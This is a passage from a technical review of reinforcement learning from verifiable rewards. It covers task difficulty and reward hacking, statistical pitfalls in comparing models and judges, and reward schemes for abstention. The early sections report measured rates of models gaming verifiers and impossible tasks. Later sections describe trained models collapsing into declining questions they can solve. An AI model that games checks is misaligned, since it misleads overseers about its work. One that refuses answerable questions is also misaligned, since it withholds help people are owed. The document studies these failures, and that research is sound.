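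In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty directly. They gave five models three puzzles at five difficulty levels each, with ten games per combination. They made the puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more. Gaming increased with difficulty for most models and puzzles. This is better evidence that difficulty causes gaming, because the rest of the task stayed the same. Longer games are an unlikely explanation in Wordle, because the harder levels allowed fewer guesses.

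The pattern also appears in logic tasks where a model must find a general rule that explains labelled examples. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found answers that reproduced the labels without stating such a rule. They counted 40 such answers in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The answers came from models trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not from the models without that training.

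That comparison can't show that the training was responsible, because the models differed in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two identical models with different verifiers. The model whose verifier checked only the labels produced a growing number of shortcuts. The other model's verifier also required the rule to work after the objects were renamed, and its number of shortcuts stayed near zero. This suggests that hard tasks do far less damage when the verifier is sound, at least in this domain.

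### Tasks with no honest solution

When a task is impossible, p is zero and every pass is false. Developers use such tasks to measure gaming, because the right response is to report the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes coding tasks with a hidden defect, such as a faulty test, that made a proper solution impossible. Anthropic used a classifier to measure how often each model gamed these tasks, both with and without an instruction to report infeasible tasks. The last column covers solvable problems that Anthropic selected because the older Sonnet 3.7 tended to game them.

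| Model | Impossible tasks | With the instruction | Solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% | 4% |

All three models gamed the impossible tasks more often than the solvable ones. This is consistent with a link between difficulty and gaming, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would compare each impossible task with a repaired version of the same task.

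Newer models still game impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of a later Anthropic report, the rate was 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. An instruction against gaming lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20.0% for Mythos Preview.

How often models game a task depends strongly on the benchmark. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found that four 2026 models gamed between 78% and 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description. The same models did so at most 2% of the time on another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and the lowest on ImpossibleBench, so neither benchmark's rate measures a general tendency to cheat.

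Impossible tasks can also enter training by accident. A problem with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because the verifier rejects every correct answer. One of the harmful hard problems in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) is to find the cost of 14 days of pills. The correct answer is $574, but the answer key gives $41, the cost of a single day, so training on this problem can only reward a wrong answer.

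### What hard problems changed inside a model

The same study looked at how training on problems of different difficulty changes a model internally. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Problems counted as easy if a small mathematics model solved them in all eight attempts, medium if it solved them in only some, and hard if it solved them in none.

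Hard problems strengthened a feature for words such as "therefore" and "so", and another for the word "is", while easy and medium problems weakened both. The study describes these features as verbose connective filler and concludes that hard problems teach a model to produce text that only looks like reasoning.

The evidence for this is thin. Each training run repeated a single problem, and there were only ten problems per class. Three of the ten hard problems never produced a reward, so only the other seven could train the model through rewards. The two features are also selected examples, and their interpretation is debatable, since the study elsewhere treats similar connectives as signs of reasoning when medium problems strengthen them.

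Training on the full set of hard problems strengthened 35 features that training on the other classes did not, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. Some of the 35 respond to real steps in an argument, such as introducing an assumption or drawing an implication, but many of the others are probably statistical artefacts.

The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.0% before training. After training on one easy problem it scored between 65.0% and 68.6%, and after one medium problem between 64.6% and 72.0%. After training on one of the seven hard problems with rewards, it scored between 48.0% and 71.4%, with four results above the starting point and three below. In one harmful run, the model learned to give answers without showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46.

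### Whether to avoid the edge of competence

Developers often prefer to train on tasks that a model usually fails but succeeds at least once in, say, 64 attempts. Some writers on AI safety argue that honest success is so rare on these tasks that training rewards whatever passes the check, and a drive to complete the task displaces the model's other values. They recommend tasks the model already solves fairly often, perhaps one time in four. Some add that repeated failure may put a model in a state resembling desperation, making it more likely to game the check.

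The false-pass calculation supports part of this argument. If the check passes 2% of wrong answers, 56% of passes are false when one attempt in 64 is correct, but only 6% are false when one in four is correct. Easier tasks therefore weaken the incentive to game the check, but they don't remove it, because a shortcut that works on many tasks can still spread.

A strict limit on difficulty means less progress on hard tasks, which may teach skills that easier ones don't. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since training on easier tasks can make a hard one learnable, as it did with the graph puzzle described earlier. In the study of sample difficulty, models trained only on medium problems averaged 0.5 to 1.0 points higher on five benchmarks than models trained on the full set. But giving hard prompts extra weight raised final accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles, and a strict limit might prevent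 such gains.

Developers could also make hard tasks safer to train on. The study reversed hard problems, supplying the answer and asking for one of the original numbers, and average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 36.9%. Better verifiers are another option, as the logic experiment showed. In a 2026 statement, Anthropic said it was working to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

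Hard and easier tasks should be compared by how much gaming they produce for the same gain in ability. Suppose a hard task teaches ten times as much as an easier one but adds a hundred times as much to the tendency to game. Ten easier tasks would then teach as much as the hard one and produce a tenth of the gaming. If the hard task added only five times as much, the ten easier tasks would produce twice as much gaming as the hard one. Nobody has measured these ratios.

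Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on tasks with success rates near 25% or near 1.5%, using a weak verifier for some copies and a strict one for others. They could then compare copies of equal ability on new tasks with planted shortcuts, and separately check how many hard problems each copy solves without shortcuts. If the copies trained on hard tasks take more shortcuts even under the strict verifier, that would favour avoiding tasks at the edge of the model's competence. If the difference appears only under the weak verifier, it would be better to fix the verifier and keep the hard tasks.

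## Comparing models and judges at equal difficulty

In any comparison of trained models, including the one just proposed, a worse model can score higher if its tasks are easier. Suppose model A solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 85% and 25%. If A is tested on 20 easy and 80 hard tasks, and B on 80 easy and 20 hard, A scores 42% and B scores 73%, even though A is better on both kinds of task.

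| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 42% |
| B | 68 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 73% |

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A comparison can favor one side in every subgroup and the other side in the pooled data if the two sides contain the subgroups in different proportions.

The remedy is to give both models the same mix. If w_s is the share of tasks of difficulty s in the common mix and p_s the model's success rate on them, the adjusted score is

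Σ w_s p_s.

With equal weights, A scores 60% and B 55%. A leads by five points whatever the weights, because it leads by five points on both easy and hard tasks. If A led on easy tasks and B on hard ones, the weights would determine which model scored higher, and reporting the two rates separately would be more informative.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise when a model has attempted few tasks at one difficulty. Model A attempted only 20 easy tasks and model B only 20 hard ones, so the five-point gap has a standard error of 6.7 points. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each model would need to attempt about 720 tasks in these proportions, or about 490 if half were easy and half hard.

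### Reversals in the records of coding agents

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a real reversal in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI coding agents. Projects accepted 53.8% of the requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the rest. But for four of the five agents, the co-authored requests had the higher acceptance rate. The agent confounded the overall comparison because OpenAI's Codex supplied 65% of the requests, had a high acceptance rate and almost never credited a co-author.

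Even within a single agent's data, the advantage of co-authored requests depended on which requests were compared. For Devin, it fell from 33.5 points to 1.6 when comparing requests within the same projects. For GitHub Copilot, it fell from 41.2 points to 36.2 within projects, and to 4.8 among requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Many of Copilot's solo requests were unfinished drafts with a single commit. Only 38 solo requests had several commits, so the last comparison could easily have missed a difference of 20 points.

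In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) split a filtered version of the same data by task type. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features. Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex for writing tests (64.7% against 59.6%), although its overall rate was much lower (61.6% against 77.9%). The mix of tasks can't explain most of the overall gap, because Codex led on bug fixes by 83.0% to 45.6%. Small subgroups are a problem here too. Claude Code had the highest rate for documentation, 92.3%, but that is 12 of 13 requests.

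### Estimating difficulty from many models' results

Task type is only a rough guide to difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results of many test takers, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies it with language models as the test takers. The simplest version is the Rasch model of 1960. It gives each model m an ability a_m and each task t a difficulty d_t, and assumes that

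P(m solves t) = σ(a_m − d_t)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A model with ability 1 solves 73% of tasks of difficulty 0 and 27% of tasks of difficulty 2. Fitting means searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable.

The formula lets us compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap. If models A and B both attempted a task, their log-odds of success differ by a_A − a_B, because the task's difficulty cancels. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this to compare a model's performance across languages. If A and B share no tasks and no other models link their tests, we could add 5 to A's ability and to the difficulty of all its tasks without changing any prediction. We then can't tell from the data whether A is strong or its tasks are easy. This is the same ambiguity as the free prompt offset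 in a reward model.

METR's time-horizon formula can be written in a similar form, σ(β(log h − log t)), where the logarithm of the horizon h replaces ability and the logarithm of the human time t replaces estimated difficulty.

The Rasch model assumes that one model's lead over another, in log-odds, is the same on every task. In the opening example, A's lead is 0.46 on easy tasks and 0.25 on hard ones, so the Rasch model would fit only approximately. A two-parameter version also gives each task a discrimination, which measures how sharply success rises with ability. Tasks with low discrimination are worth checking because *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many of them had wrong answer keys. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) also places models and tasks in a shared space. The distance between a model and a task affects the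 predicted success rate, so the predictions can allow for a model doing unusually badly on particular tasks.

Difficulty estimates also need many test takers. If 100 models each attempt a task once and half succeed, the difficulty estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 even when the models' abilities are known. If only five succeed, the standard error is about 0.46. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

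Difficulty estimates may not carry over to translations. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared difficulty rankings between language versions of two benchmarks and found average correlations of only 0.48 and 0.47 with the two-parameter model. Noisy estimates may partly explain these low correlations. *The Masked Advantage*, by contrast, assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language.

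### Good predictions with poor difficulty estimates

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected 415,470 outcomes from AI agents attempting tasks in 17 benchmarks, where an agent is a model together with the software through which it acts. They fitted a Rasch model and examined how well a task's difficulty could be predicted before any agent attempts it.

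A common test of such predictions is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted score is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, so a method can get a high AUC by identifying the strong agents. Krsteski and Meyer showed this by replacing the fitted difficulties with much cruder ones.

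| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC | Task pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the outcomes | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% (all tied) |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | 0% (all tied) |
| Fitted values, shuffled | 0.610 | 50% |

Treating all tasks as equally difficult still gives an AUC of 0.715, because successes tend to come from stronger agents. Using the benchmark's average raises the AUC to 0.806, even though it doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The difficulties in the top row come from the outcomes being scored, so that row isn't a prediction.

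Krsteski and Meyer therefore judged their own predictor by how well it ranked tasks within a benchmark. It used features such as how uncertain small language models were about each next token in a written analysis of the task. Its rankings correlated with the fitted difficulties at 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and at 0.23 on a benchmark left out of training. The predictor is far from a replacement for real attempts, but it needs about 25 times fewer tokens than ten attempts per task.

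A task's fitted difficulty can also reflect defects in the task. Agents solved one programming task in 9% of attempts, although the predictor had rated its difficulty as about average. An OpenAI audit had flagged that task for missing information in its description. Another task was easier than predicted, and the audit had discussed it as a case where models may have seen the solution in training. These are two hand-picked examples, but they suggest that large gaps between predicted and fitted difficulty could help developers find faulty tasks.

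### A test of difficulty as the cause of bias in judges

Judges also need a fair comparison, because their scores may depend on the prompt as well as the answer. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four language-model judges on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The language-model judges' average scores differed between languages by about half a point on a five-point scale. Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores.

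The judges still usually preferred the better of two answers in the same language, because a score shift shared by both answers doesn't change which ranks higher. But with one passing score for all languages, the reward models' acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Subtracting each language's average score reduced the typical gap from 33 points to 12. The remaining gap was partly due to changes of language raising some answers' scores more than others'.

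Difficulty was a plausible cause of the score differences between languages. Zhou and colleagues measured it by surprise, meaning how improbable the whole answer was under the language model underlying each reward model, rather than by success rate. Languages with more surprising text received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so reward models may give higher scores to text that is hard for them. If that were the whole explanation, more surprising answers should also score higher within each language.

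Separate regressions within the 23 languages didn't show this consistently. The average slope was positive in ten of the 16 combinations of reward model and task category and negative in the other six, all of which involved chat tasks. Adding language to a regression that already included surprise significantly improved the fit in 15 of the 16 combinations.

Content difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the bias. The experiment's design is stronger evidence for this than the regressions are. Every language had the same prompts and answers, so differences in content difficulty can't explain why one language scored higher than another. The regressions are harder to interpret because total surprise grows with answer length, so their slopes may partly reflect how each reward model treats long answers.

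### What "easy" and "hard" mean in RM-Bench

Some benchmarks use "easy" and "hard" for something other than the difficulty of the prompt. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one when their styles vary. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

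In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that favours length and formatting gets them right. In the three "hard" ones, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. In the remaining three, called "normal", both answers have the same style. All three splits contain the same prompts, so prompt difficulty can't cause the differences between them.

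Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove style bias from a reward model with nine billion parameters by changing the weights of the preference pairs used to train it.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The original model did worse than chance on the hard split because style often misled it. The new weights raised accuracy there by 14.2 points and lowered it on the easy split by 14.0. The model now relied less on style and was about as accurate as before when styles matched. Reading the labels as prompt difficulty would wrongly suggest that it had become better at hard questions and worse at easy ones. To study both style and prompt difficulty, researchers could take the benchmark's mathematics problems, which come from MATH, and report the three style splits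 separately for each MATH difficulty level.

### When partial credit and complete success disagree

The effect of difficulty also depends on what counts as success. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks where other agents give outdated or contradictory information. Each task has several required checks. The pass rate is the share of tasks that pass every check, while the mean score is the average share of checks passed. The study rates a task as easy if its reference solution takes up to nine steps, medium if it takes 10 or 11, and hard if it takes 12 or more.

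| Model | Pass rate: easy / medium / hard | Mean score: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.2 / 28.1 / 18.6 | 68.9 / 70.1 / 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.2 / 25.0 / 13.6 | 67.4 / 68.5 / 51.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.3 / 23.2 / 12.1 | 55.8 / 61.6 / 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.5 / 11.2 / 4.3 | 34.5 / 42.7 / 34.4 |

Fourteen of the 15 models had a lower pass rate on the medium tasks than on the easy ones, but all 15 had a higher mean score. The medium tasks were therefore harder by pass rate but slightly easier by mean score. Every model had a lower pass rate and a lower mean score on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The rise in mean score from easy to medium is within the margin of error for several models, and all 15 attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would be.

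The mean score and the pass rate can diverge because a task passes only if every check succeeds. If each check succeeded independently 70% of the time, a task with four checks would pass 24% of the time. With six checks at 75%, the mean score would be higher but the pass rate would be only 18%. The pass rate also depends on how failures cluster. Take ten tasks with five checks each and 15 failed checks in total. The mean score is 70% however the failures are distributed, but seven tasks pass if the failures all fall on three tasks, and none pass if they are spread over all ten. Lai and colleagues found that failures clustered more on easier tasks, which helps keep the pass rate up on those tasks.

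The limit on actions also affects difficulty. Most models could take 20 actions per task, while GPT-6 Astra could take 40, so its lead was not measured under equal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 12.8% to 29.2% when its limit went from 20 to 40.

### What a sound comparison reports

To show that training helped on hard tasks, developers need to label tasks by difficulty before training and use separate attempts to measure the starting success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every task, and we label the tasks it fails on one attempt "hard" and the rest "easy". If we also use that attempt as the baseline, success on the "hard" tasks will rise from 0% to about 50% on the next test, and success on the "easy" ones will fall from 100% to about 50%, even if training changes nothing. The MATH500 results for HA-DW avoid this problem by using the difficulty ratings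 supplied with the dataset.

A report should state the number of tasks in each difficulty group. The percentages in *CLASHarness* imply 140 hard tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's 18.6% has a margin of error of about six points either way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives these counts and tests whether agents that behave consistently over repeated runs are more often right. Consistent agents were more often right on easy questions for three of four models, but three models showed the opposite pattern on the 36 hard questions. For one of those three, the comparison was between nine consistent cases and 24 inconsistent ones. The reversal disappeared when the study gave credit for answers that partly matched the reference, so a report also needs to state its scoring rule.

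Evaluations should count abstentions separately within each difficulty group. Suppose one model attempts 20 of 100 hard tasks and solves 12, while another attempts all 100 and solves 30. The first model solves 60% of the tasks it attempts but only 12% of all the tasks, while the second solves 30% by either measure. Reporting 12 correct, 8 wrong and 80 abstentions for the first model, and 30 correct and 70 wrong for the second, lets readers decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

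## Rewards for saying "I don't know"

In training, the developer has to specify numerically how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, a judgment that readers of an evaluation can make for themselves. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns more on average than "I don't know", so the policy learns to guess. A common remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer.

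Let p now be the success rate among the answers that the policy attempts, leaving out abstentions. An attempt earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

and an abstention earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

This abstention threshold is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 3 it is 75%. A policy that is right 60% of the time gains 0.2 per attempt when λ = 1 and loses 0.6 when λ = 3.

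A per-prompt baseline can't remove this effect of difficulty. It cancels only what all responses to a prompt have in common, and the gap between attempting and abstaining is a difference between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy attempts an answer with probability a, controlled by a single parameter as in the earlier example. With any baseline, the expected update to that parameter is

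a(1 − a) [ (1 + λ)p − λ ].

The update is positive on prompts above the threshold and negative on prompts below it, so difficulty now determines which response training favours.

Declining to answer may be what the developer wants. It is useful caution when the model would probably be wrong and a wrong answer would be harmful, but it is avoidance when training has made the model decline questions it can solve. To tell the two apart, we can make the model answer the questions it declined and check whether its success rate on them exceeds the threshold for answering.

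### One abstention among seven failures

Suppose a group of eight contains seven wrong answers and one abstention. Without a penalty for errors, every reward would be zero, so the group would provide no training signal. With a penalty, the abstention gets a large positive advantage.

| λ | Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
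| 1 | wrong | −1 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 1 | abstention | 0 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| 3 | wrong | −3 | −0.375 | −0.38 |
| 3 | abstention | 0 | +2.625 | +2.65 |

After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the abstention has the same advantage as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones. The size of the penalty no longer affects the advantages in this group.

The same thing happens when seven responses abstain and one attempts an answer. The attempt gets +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is, so its average advantage is 2.65(2p − 1). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, point out that this moves the threshold to 50% when the policy rarely answers. With λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, but GRPO would then encourage answers to questions with success rates between 50% and 82%. As the policy answers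 those questions more often, the intended penalty takes effect again and lowers the answer rate. The rate settles at roughly 1/G, which depends on the group size G instead of the chosen penalty. With λ = 1, the intended threshold is already 50%, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Four penalties on grade-school mathematics

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how the penalty affects abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know" if the model was not sure. They subtracted the group mean from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempted answers were correct. The critical penalty, at which an average attempt earns nothing, was therefore

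λ* = p/(1 − p) = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties, then tested it on 500 new problems. The untrained model abstained on 2% of these problems.

| Penalty | λ | Success rate needed | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ*/4 (two runs) | 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 λ* | 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 λ* | 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 λ* (two runs) | 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% in both |

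At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the average attempt lost points at first, yet the model kept answering. Its accuracy on attempted training problems passed the required 75% within 40 steps, before abstentions could replace the attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between accuracy and abstention. Accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing, which suggests that the gain didn't come just from skipping hard problems.

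In this run, the model abstained more often on harder problems. It declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the rest. It still answered most of the harder problems, even though its earlier success rate on them was below 75%. Some of those success rates probably rose during training, and this was a single run.

At four times the critical penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped attempting problems. It then declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A few of those successes may have been luck, since a model with an 80% chance of solving a problem will solve it eight times in a row 17% of the time. But luck can't plausibly explain all of them, so much of the declining was avoidance.

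Bottman and Oblomkov tested the race more directly on logic puzzles, where the safe option was an unsupported claim instead of an abstention. Some runs used a real verifier, and others used a lottery that rewarded attempts at random at the model's initial success rate, so improving didn't increase the reward. Slightly below the critical point, all four runs with the verifier recovered, while all four with the lottery collapsed. Giving valid attempts a large reward at first and reducing it once the model had improved also helped. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small λ and raise it later, but they didn't try this.

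### How hard questions can silence easy ones

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a harsh penalty that pushes it towards "I don't know" on hard questions can also make that response more likely on easy ones.

Che and colleagues showed this on trivia questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. They tracked its choices on 500 new easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

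The model has trouble recovering because the expected update contains the factor a(1 − a). As the probability of answering approaches zero, so does the update, even on prompts where answering would earn more reward. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the usual penalty contains the same vanishing factor. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps before its median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65.

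The collapse is hard to detect from the training curve. Abstaining on everything earns zero, which is better than the negative average the model started with, so the mean reward rises throughout the collapse.

### A fixed reward of zero

The best-known method, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses λ = 1. *TruthRL* trains models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. It also varies the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. If the reward for abstaining is c, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > c, so the threshold is (1 + c)/2. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents.

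| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for saying "I don't know" from −1 to 0 lowered the share of wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and the share of correct answers by only 3.7. If the trained models were otherwise equally able, only about 16% of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer, so the added caution was useful. Raising the reward again to +0.5 lowered the share of wrong answers by another 3.6 points and the share of correct answers by 6.1, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is best, but their main score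 is the share correct minus the share wrong, which assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a correct one does good (λ = 1).

On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The model trained with a reward of −1 for abstaining was wrong on nearly all the questions in the subset. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, the TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training.

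Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided a collapse partly because a model that answered all the training questions may not have lost points. That may not be the whole explanation. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B initially answered correctly only 39% of the CRAG test questions it attempted, well below the 50% threshold. After training, it still attempted a third of the test questions and got 74% of those right.

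Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalized in any group that also contains at least one correct answer. This is true only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.625, so the abstention has a positive advantage.

### A reward that moves with the group

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. They propose a reward of 1 − 2p̂ instead, where p̂ is the share of attempts in a group that are correct. This reward is +1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

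But this reward doesn't change the threshold below which abstaining is best. Abstaining earns 1 − 2p and an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better only if p is below 50%, as with the fixed reward of zero. The reward does double the gap between the two options, which strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard prompts and to attempt easy ones.

Pan and colleagues also found a side effect. The table shows the advantages under three schemes for a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions (p̂ = 0.25).

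| Scheme | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward of 0 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Reward of 1 − 2p̂ | +1.26 | +0.63 | −1.26 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | +0.88 | −1.13 |

Putting 1 − 2p̂ into the reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which weakens the signal from the rare correct answer. TIAR therefore computes the usual advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the abstentions' advantages.

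The measured benefit is small. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce. Abstention F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are warranted. TIAR's accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the fixed reward. Each result comes from one training run, and a weaker version of the adjustment made both measures collapse, so chance may explain much of the difference.

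### A reward set before training

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several steps. Agents received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and, in one setup, 0.05 for abstaining. Under those rewards, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the agent succeeds more than 5% of the time. Yet an agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions. With an abstention reward of zero, the same training produced an agent that answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

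GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards probably explains this. When one response in a group abstains and all the others fail, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, even though its reward is only 0.05. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search will produce many such groups. Once most responses in a group are abstentions, an answer needs more than a 50% chance of being correct to be favored over abstaining, instead of 5%, which makes it hard for the agent to start answering again.

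Their method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), first measures the success rate p₀ on each question with a model trained without abstention. The basic reward for abstaining is

1 − p₀^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ encourages answering. AWA-RL also lowers the reward when the whole batch abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the batch abstains less. The table shows results as percentages. Agents with a head start had first learned from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model.

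| Training | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| From scratch | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 59.1 |
| With head start | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| With head start | 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| With head start | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 66.4 |

AWA-RL prevented the collapse when training started from scratch. When training had a head start, it produced about two percentage points more correct answers than a fixed reward, at a similar abstention rate.

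Before the batch correction, AWA-RL's abstention reward depends on past success, which may discourage the agent from learning questions that used to be hard. With γ = 0.2, a question with a measured success rate of 10% has an abstention reward of 0.37, so abstaining still gives a higher expected reward if the agent later learns to solve it 30% of the time. A question measured at 80% has an abstention reward of only 0.04, so answering would give the higher expected reward at the same 30% success rate.

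### Penalties for declining answerable questions

Some questions have no answer, for example because they leave out a necessary number. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture in which about 30% of questions were unanswerable. On those questions, "I don't know" received a reward of 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer received 1 and a wrong one 0. They varied the penalty for declining an answerable question.

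| Penalty for declining | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The penalty matters because the model can't always tell whether a question is answerable. Suppose it puts the chance that a question is unanswerable at 30% and would explain the gap correctly if there were one. Let p be its chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable. Without a penalty, declining earns 0.3 on average and attempting earns 0.7p, so the model should decline unless p exceeds 43%. With a penalty of 1 for declining an answerable question, declining earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so attempting is always better.

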